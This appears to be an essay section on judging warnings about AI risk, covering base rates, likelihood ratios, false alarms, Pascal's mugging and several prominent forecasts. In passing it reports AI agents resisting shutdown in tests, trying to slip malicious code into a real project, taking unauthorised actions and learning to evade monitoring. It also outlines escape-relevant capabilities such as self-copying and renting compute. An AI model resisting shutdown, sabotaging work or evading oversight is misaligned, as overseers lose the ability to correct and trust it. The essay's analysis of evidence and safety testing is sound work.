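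Even the first comparison can't support a very low figure. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, if something has never happened in *n* comparable trials, and every underlying rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(*n* + 2). Landau-Taylor describes eight popular fears before AI, so the rule gives one in ten. Someone who also counted 90 obscure prophecies would get one in a hundred. Neither figure is a serious estimate of the risk from AI, but they show how much the result depends on which fears one counts.

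Several of the eight predictions haven't had a proper test either. For example, some scientists expect a nuclear winter to follow a large nuclear war, but there has been no such war. Landau-Taylor cites better evidence against nuclear winter, including smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 that cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than the models predicted. The warning about superintelligence is also conditional. The years without superintelligence count against people who said it would have arrived by now, but they don't test what would happen after someone builds it.

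A better comparison would account for why a prediction failed. Ehrlich's failed because people adapted, and bad harvests don't stop farmers from planting better wheat. An AI system that resisted correction could work against people's attempts to adapt. A sceptic can fairly reply that this assumes AI systems will resist, which is the point in dispute. The record is therefore a reason to expect people to solve problems that don't react to their efforts, but it is weaker evidence about a problem that might.

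### Why a clean record on extinction is weak evidence

Anyone alive to check will find that every earlier prediction of human extinction was wrong, whether the past dangers were tiny or large. A lack of past extinctions is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a lack of past plane crashes, since people would still be around to count the crashes. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

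Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. By this reasoning, surviving many supposed dangers is some evidence that they were not very dangerous.

Smaller catastrophes provide evidence without survivorship bias, because survivors would have recorded them. If new technologies had often come close to killing everyone, we would expect some to have killed a tenth or a third of humanity, and none has. Survivorship bias also doesn't excuse Ehrlich's failed prediction, because the famines he predicted would have left billions of people alive to report them.

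### GPT-2

People who doubt warnings about AI often cite the language model GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and release a much smaller version. Packt Hub reported that OpenAI was worried about misleading news articles and mass-produced fake and phishing content. Headlines turned these concerns into the claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

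Experts disagreed at the time about whether OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai set out the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the time between releases allowed study of the risks and benefits. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not know of every threat, and that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more coherently.

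Olson wrote in The Straits Times that after the release "nothing happened" beyond greater intrigue about OpenAI. That is about right for GPT-2. The delay can't explain much of this, because two computer science graduates published their own version of the full model three months before OpenAI did. But people later used better models for what OpenAI had feared. In 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence campaigns had used its models, though none had gained a much larger audience as a result. The warning was therefore wrong about GPT-2 but partly right about its successors, although these campaigns did less harm than people feared in 2019.

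The GPT-2 episode is a reason to doubt AI companies when they call a particular model dangerous. It is weak evidence about loss of control, because OpenAI was worried about what people would do with GPT-2 and never claimed that it would act on its own. It was also a poor guide to Mythos. Olson used it to cast doubt on Anthropic's warning that Mythos could find flaws in widely used software, but the test in which an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project took place three months later.

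### Whether people stop listening

False alarms can also make people ignore a true warning later. Jones claims that years of alarms about AI have left the public unsure what to believe, but he offers no evidence. In the polls of September 2026, most Americans were concerned about human survival. The polls show no sign that people have stopped listening, though concern might have been higher without the earlier alarms.

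The best evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths. Joseph Trainor and colleagues later found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves.

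Other researchers have not found this effect. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and reported in 2019 that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. Respondents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. False alarms seem to reduce people's response in some circumstances, but nobody has shown that they always do.

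Tornado warnings also differ from warnings about AI in ways that could matter. One weather service issues them all, and people learn within an hour whether a tornado has come. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree, and most of these warnings won't be settled for years.

In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer that sometimes raised false alarms. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly affect whether participants followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing did affect this, and it also improved their decisions. This is a reason for people who warn about AI to say "10%" when they mean 10%, although that figure has no track record, unlike a frost forecast.

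## What evidence separates a credible warning from an alarmist one

A warning that comes with a probability is easier to act on than one that doesn't, but the probability may be unsupported. A warning needs more support when it is used to justify more drastic action. For example, a smell of gas is enough reason to open the windows and call an engineer, but not to demolish the house.

A warning is credible if the evidence is strong enough to justify a stated response, and alarmist if its confidence or urgency goes beyond the evidence. The same warning can therefore be credible as a reason to test AI systems but alarmist as a reason to ban them. An alarmist warning can still turn out to be true. If someone finds one rusty bolt in a bridge and announces that the bridge will certainly fall tonight, it might fall, but one rusty bolt isn't enough evidence to be certain.

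A warning's tone is a poor guide to its credibility. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) wonders whether Evan Hubinger's post about human extinction provoked a strong reaction because of its "maniacally cheery exclamation mark", but the punctuation doesn't affect whether Hubinger's estimate is right.

### How far evidence should move an estimate

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A reader can apply it by converting the starting probability into odds, multiplying the odds by the ratio and converting the result back into a probability.

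A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. If the evidence is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If it is only 1.1 times as likely, the odds become 1.1 to 9, or about 11%.

Dramatic evidence can be weak. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it wants to escape. Training may have left it with that aim, or the user may have steered the conversation towards a story about an AI that wants to escape. Chatbots readily write such stories, so the message is nearly as likely without the aim as with it.

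Pieces of evidence count separately only if they are independent. Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of being true. Three independent findings, each three times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false, would raise that chance to 75%. Three newspaper articles about one such finding should raise it only to 25%, the same as the finding alone.

People who disagree about the warning often disagree about these ratios too. After the Hugging Face break-in, a sceptic might say that any badly supervised system would cheat on a test, so the incident is weak evidence about losing control. A believer might say that the incident was much more likely if AI systems are hard to control. They may still disagree after putting a number on the ratio, but to do so each has to estimate how likely the incident would have been if they were wrong.

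### Marks of a credible warning

A credible warning includes the steps that would lead to harm, so that other people can check each one. Jacob Coxon admitted after his resignation that he needed to work on this, and Gulf News quotes him as writing that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". That is a weakness, though a warning can explain how harm would happen without predicting every detail. A chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them, because so many beginners have lost before. There is no comparable record of conflicts between people and superintelligent machines, so the warning has to explain why there would be a conflict at all.

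The warning should also include a prediction that somebody can check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts often make forecasts too vague to be wrong. Harford's invented example is a forecast that the economy of Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis", which defines neither "crisis" nor "soon". Tetlock's remedy was to choose an objective measure, set a deadline and wait.

Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true is no help if the forecast is that everyone will die. Tetlock is now involved in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses to the death of a tenth of humanity. If the small harms happen much more or less often than predicted, that is a reason to revise the forecasts of large ones. It would be a weak reason if large disasters had different causes from small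 ones.

A warning that gives a date for catastrophe needs evidence for the date as well as the danger. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) points out that dangerous capabilities could exist by 2030 but not be deployed, or be deployed but not defeat the safeguards and kill everyone by then. One measure of AI capabilities comes from METR, which tracks the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI agents complete half the time. Davila Montenegro, a physicist, considers progress on such tests relevant to forecasting, but he says that turning the trend into a deadline for catastrophe requires a causal model, which the trend doesn't provide.

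Independent replication guards against luck, mistakes and the interests of whoever ran the first test. A control condition shows how often a behaviour appears without its supposed cause, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The shutdown experiments show why both are useful. Palisade's first test alone would have left readers too worried. Google DeepMind ran a version with clearer instructions, but that result alone would have been too reassuring, since some models still resisted in Palisade's larger follow-up.

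Replication and controls can directly test only claims about what AI systems do, because nobody can repeat human extinction or run a controlled experiment on it. A warning about larger dangers is more credible if it relies on smaller claims that people have tested in this way.

A warning should be only as confident as its evidence, but it often becomes more confident as others repeat it. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), for example, turned Hubinger's ten-year estimate into a forecast for 2030. Davila Montenegro advises editors to keep the word "could" in headlines and to say near the top of an article whether a claim comes from an experiment, a forecast or a hypothetical scenario.

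Finally, people who give a warning should be able to say what would change their minds, so that evidence can count against the warning. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, finds that people disagree about AI risk mainly over causes and predictions, and less over moral values. Observations can help settle disagreements about causes and predictions.

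People who agree on what evidence to look for may still disagree about how much it would show, and their views may converge slowly. In an adversarial collaboration run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert spent 31 hours reading and arguing and the median superforecaster spent 80, but their estimates hardly converged.

### The same marks for reassurances

Reassurances need evidence too. Jensen Huang named an event and a deadline when he said there is a "0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world, but no evidence could justify that much certainty.

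Wide disagreement among forecasts of AI catastrophe is a good reason to distrust any single number, but not a reason to prefer low ones. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on prediction, says the forecasts are "all over the place because we are clueless". One group of nine forecasters, for example, gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, far above the superforecasters' figures for 2100, though part of the gap comes from the different dates and outcomes. Véliz adds that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. She may be right, but that claim needs some support other than everyone's ignorance.

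The newsletter Big Technology calls the extinction risk "completely unquantifiable". That is no reason for comfort, and the newsletter itself says it would be unwise to discount the fears completely.

Michael Vermeer's team at RAND took a more careful approach. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they tried to refute the hypothesis "No scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". Sceptics should look for the strongest case against their own view, as this team did. They concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, though communities that isolated themselves would be hard to reach. The greenhouse gases needed to make the Earth uninhabitable would weigh less than the plastic people produce every year.

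The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis too hard to refute, because a scenario can justify precautions without being conclusive. Vermeer doesn't use the hypothesis to dismiss the risk. He writes that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could kill everyone.

### Observations that would change the estimates

AI systems have already taken unauthorised actions, so new evidence about such actions mainly concerns how common they are in ordinary use and whether any systems have lasting aims of their own. The claims about losing control and extinction need other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the research synthesis by Bengio and colleagues, lists abilities that an AI system would probably need to escape human control, including evading oversight and copying itself to new computers. It reports that models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud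 computing.

| Claim | What would raise confidence | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take unauthorised actions | Agents do so in ordinary use despite normal safeguards. An agent keeps pursuing an old goal after someone gives it an unrelated task. | Audits of ordinary use find almost no cases where agents had the opportunity. Rates keep falling as models improve, even in tests that the models don't recognise. |
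| People could lose control | An agent rents computers and keeps a copy of itself running after its developer tries to stop it. Overseers keep missing sabotage that testers have planted. | Overseers catch planted sabotage quickly, even when a model tries to hide it. Hospitals and power companies pass drills with their AI systems switched off. |
| Loss of control could end in extinction | Automated factories and power plants can maintain themselves without people. AI systems can carry out dangerous laboratory work without human help. | Machines continue to depend on human maintenance. In exercises, inspectors detect engineered outbreaks and secret production of greenhouse gases early. |

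A fall in observed misbehaviour is weaker evidence of improvement if the models may have learned to hide it. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising models for trying to evade oversight can lead them to produce outputs that evade the monitoring instead. This is why the table's criteria include tests that the models don't recognise as tests.

A clean audit is more reassuring if it covers more runs. If inspectors examine 1,000 independent runs in which an agent had a real opportunity to misbehave, and find no misbehavior, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. A company with a million such runs a day could then have up to about 3,000 cases daily. After a clean audit of a million runs, the upper limit would be about three cases a day.

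Planting sabotage is a good test because it checks the human overseers as well as the AI system. Suppose a sceptic expects overseers to catch 95% of planted faults and a believer expects them to catch 60%. The chance that they catch ten out of ten is about 60% if the sceptic is right and 0.6% if the believer is right, so a perfect score would favour the sceptic's view by a factor of about 100. It would be weaker evidence about a future system that could invent sabotage its testers had never thought of.

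### When a small risk justifies action

People insure their houses without expecting them to burn down. Deciding what to do about a risk requires estimating how likely it is, how well the precautions work, and what their downsides are.

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and halves the chance of losing 1,000 units. If the chance of the loss is *p* without the measure, the measure saves 500 × *p* units on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 0.2%. It saves 50 units if *p* is 10%, but half a unit if *p* is 0.1%.

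The threshold depends on the measure. If the measure cost 100 units instead of 1, the risk would have to be above 20% to justify it. If it cost 1 unit but reduced the risk by only a hundredth, the threshold would be 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can therefore support independent testing and oppose a worldwide ban without contradiction. Evidence that the risk is large does not show that any particular measure would reduce it.

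In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

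Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals argued for hours that cold weather made a launch too dangerous. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and the launch killed all seven astronauts. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers had estimated about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68. NASA's engineers had no long record of launches to draw on, but their estimate was much closer to that rate than the managers' target.

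Price accepts that the comparison with AI is imperfect. The engineers had designed the part that failed, and the launch was the next morning. For AI, he suggests the safety of commercial flights, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. That limit may be a good standard for deciding when to investigate. But nobody could show in advance that a new technology was that safe, so requiring such proof before building advanced AI would amount to a ban, which has drawbacks of its own.

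Vermeer gives those costs more weight. He opposes shutting down AI development because people care a lot about its likely benefits, but he thinks safety research is worthwhile even for people who doubt the extinction risk. He also recommends measures that would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics.

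### Pascal's mugging and untestable forecasts

If the possible loss is large enough, the same arithmetic seems to justify almost anything. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that a future civilisation descended from ours might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. According to *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than a billion billion lives. By that reasoning, anything that might slightly reduce the risk is more important than every present need.

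Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to act as if God exists. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits the finite version to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In it, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use supernatural powers to kill a million billion people if you refuse. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he can do it. The expected loss from refusing is then 1,000 lives, so by expected value you should hand over the wallet. If you become more sceptical, he can offset that by threatening more people.

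The usual reply is that warnings about AI don't depend on tiny probabilities. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, puts the risk from AI over the next century at roughly 10% and denies that he is making a Pascal's Wager argument. Price likewise says that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply assumes the disputed figure, but it would hold even if the figure were much lower, since a one-in-a-thousand risk is still a billion times as likely as the mugger's threat.

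But a particular action may have only a tiny effect on a large risk. If somebody seeks funding for a project that might lower the risk by one part in a trillion, and justifies it by the size of the future, the problem returns even if the risk is 10%. People who support a measure should therefore show that it would reduce the risk by a worthwhile amount.

*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) proposes further safeguards. Before people let such a calculation persuade them, they should have a reliable lower limit for the probability and an upper limit for the impact, and should look for rival dangers that score as high or higher. Looking for rival dangers deals with the mugger, because some other being is about as likely to punish you for paying him. For AI, one rival danger is that a precaution makes things worse, for instance if a pause by careful companies lets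 a careless one take the lead.

*Exceeding Expectations* proposes a different decision rule, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching some. When people are already very uncertain about outcomes, this rule supports many ordinary precautions against moderate risks, but it doesn't require anyone to stake everything on a minuscule chance of an enormous gain, as in Pascal's mugging.

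Vermeer objects that the probabilities in extinction forecasts are really prophecies. If he is right, multiplying such a probability by an enormous loss gives a precise answer that no evidence supports.

Price replies that experts often have to derive probabilities from qualitative judgement, and that nobody can avoid doing so when a decision is due, since doing nothing is also a choice. Vermeer's own advice depends on such an estimate. He thinks people shouldn't give up AI's benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe", which is sensible if the risk is 1% but would be reckless if it were 50%. His criticism is a good reason to use ranges and to test how much a decision depends on the assumptions, but people still need some estimate to make the decision.

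Harford adds that a correct figure may still be of little use. He retells a story about a mainframe maker that forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may have been accurate, but the company had not seriously considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to spend money on disease surveillance or on ways to switch AI systems off.

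### Four statements

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. He was reporting a discovery more than warning of a danger, but like Coxon he was an insider, and he lost his job over the claim. His main evidence was a transcript of conversations in which LaMDA generated statements that it was a person and was afraid of being switched off.

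Lemoine's transcript is weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient, because LaMDA would have been about as likely to give the same answers if it wasn't. Lemoine had told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and LaMDA agreed. Janelle Shane, who writes about AI, then asked another language model almost the same question with "a squirrel" in place of "sentient", and it agreed too. When a reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that it was telling her what she wanted to hear, which could equally explain its answers to him.

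The Los Angeles Times describes a precedent from the 1960s, when people attributed emotions to Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot ELIZA even though they knew it was a machine. None of this proves that LaMDA felt nothing, but Lemoine's evidence could justify further study at most, and he was far more confident than it warranted.

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2025 that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. They specify a mechanism, explaining how training could produce unintended goals and why a superintelligence would pursue them at people's expense. Their warning is weaker on checkable predictions because they consider the outcome much easier to foresee than the path to it. The incidents of 2026 fit their account, but they fit a 20% estimate of the risk almost as well, so they give little support for near-certainty.

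Near-certainty about extinction also requires near-certainty about every step leading to it, because a chain of events can't be more probable than its least probable step. Anyone who is 95% sure of extinction must be at least 95% sure that people would fail to correct the system and that the system would then kill everyone. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence in either step, so the statement is alarmist as defined here, though it could still be true. The danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe is credible enough to justify testing and research. Their proposed ban doesn't require near-certainty either, since someone who put the risk at 20% might reasonably support it, depending on its drawbacks and whether it would work.

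Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for a specific event in a specific period, and he gave a likely route to it, through AI systems that improve themselves. He also allowed that it might not happen. The estimate's weakness is that he offered it as a personal judgement, so outsiders can't retrace how he got from the evidence to 10% instead of 1%. Geoffrey Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable" but told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

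According to Harford, the AI systems in Tetlock's project put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would have killed a billion people by 2050, so Hubinger's estimate implies a 2050 risk more than double the AI systems' figure. The systems have no track record on such questions either.

Hubinger's statement is a credible report of what an informed person believes, but not a credible measurement of the risk. It justifies cheap precautions, because the measure that costs 1 unit would still be worth buying even if he had overestimated the risk fortyfold. Very expensive precautions would need better evidence.

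Bengio and colleagues' assessment of loss of control meets most of the criteria. They define the outcome, name the capabilities, tendencies and conditions that would have to combine to produce it, and report that some experts find the scenarios implausible. They give no probability and acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the behaviour seen in today's models would develop into a loss of control. Their assessment supports preparation. Their caution also makes it less useful to governments, because they say it is hard to determine how capable a model must be before safeguards should become compulsory.

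The assessment appeared in February 2026, and later evidence has made parts of it out of date. It said that AI agents reliably failed on longer tasks, but that the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days. The assessment also said that models that showed worrying behaviour in experiments usually failed in basic ways or were detected. OpenAI was slow to discover what its agents were doing, which weakens that claim. It doesn't weaken the judgement that current systems can't escape human control, because the company could still stop the agents.
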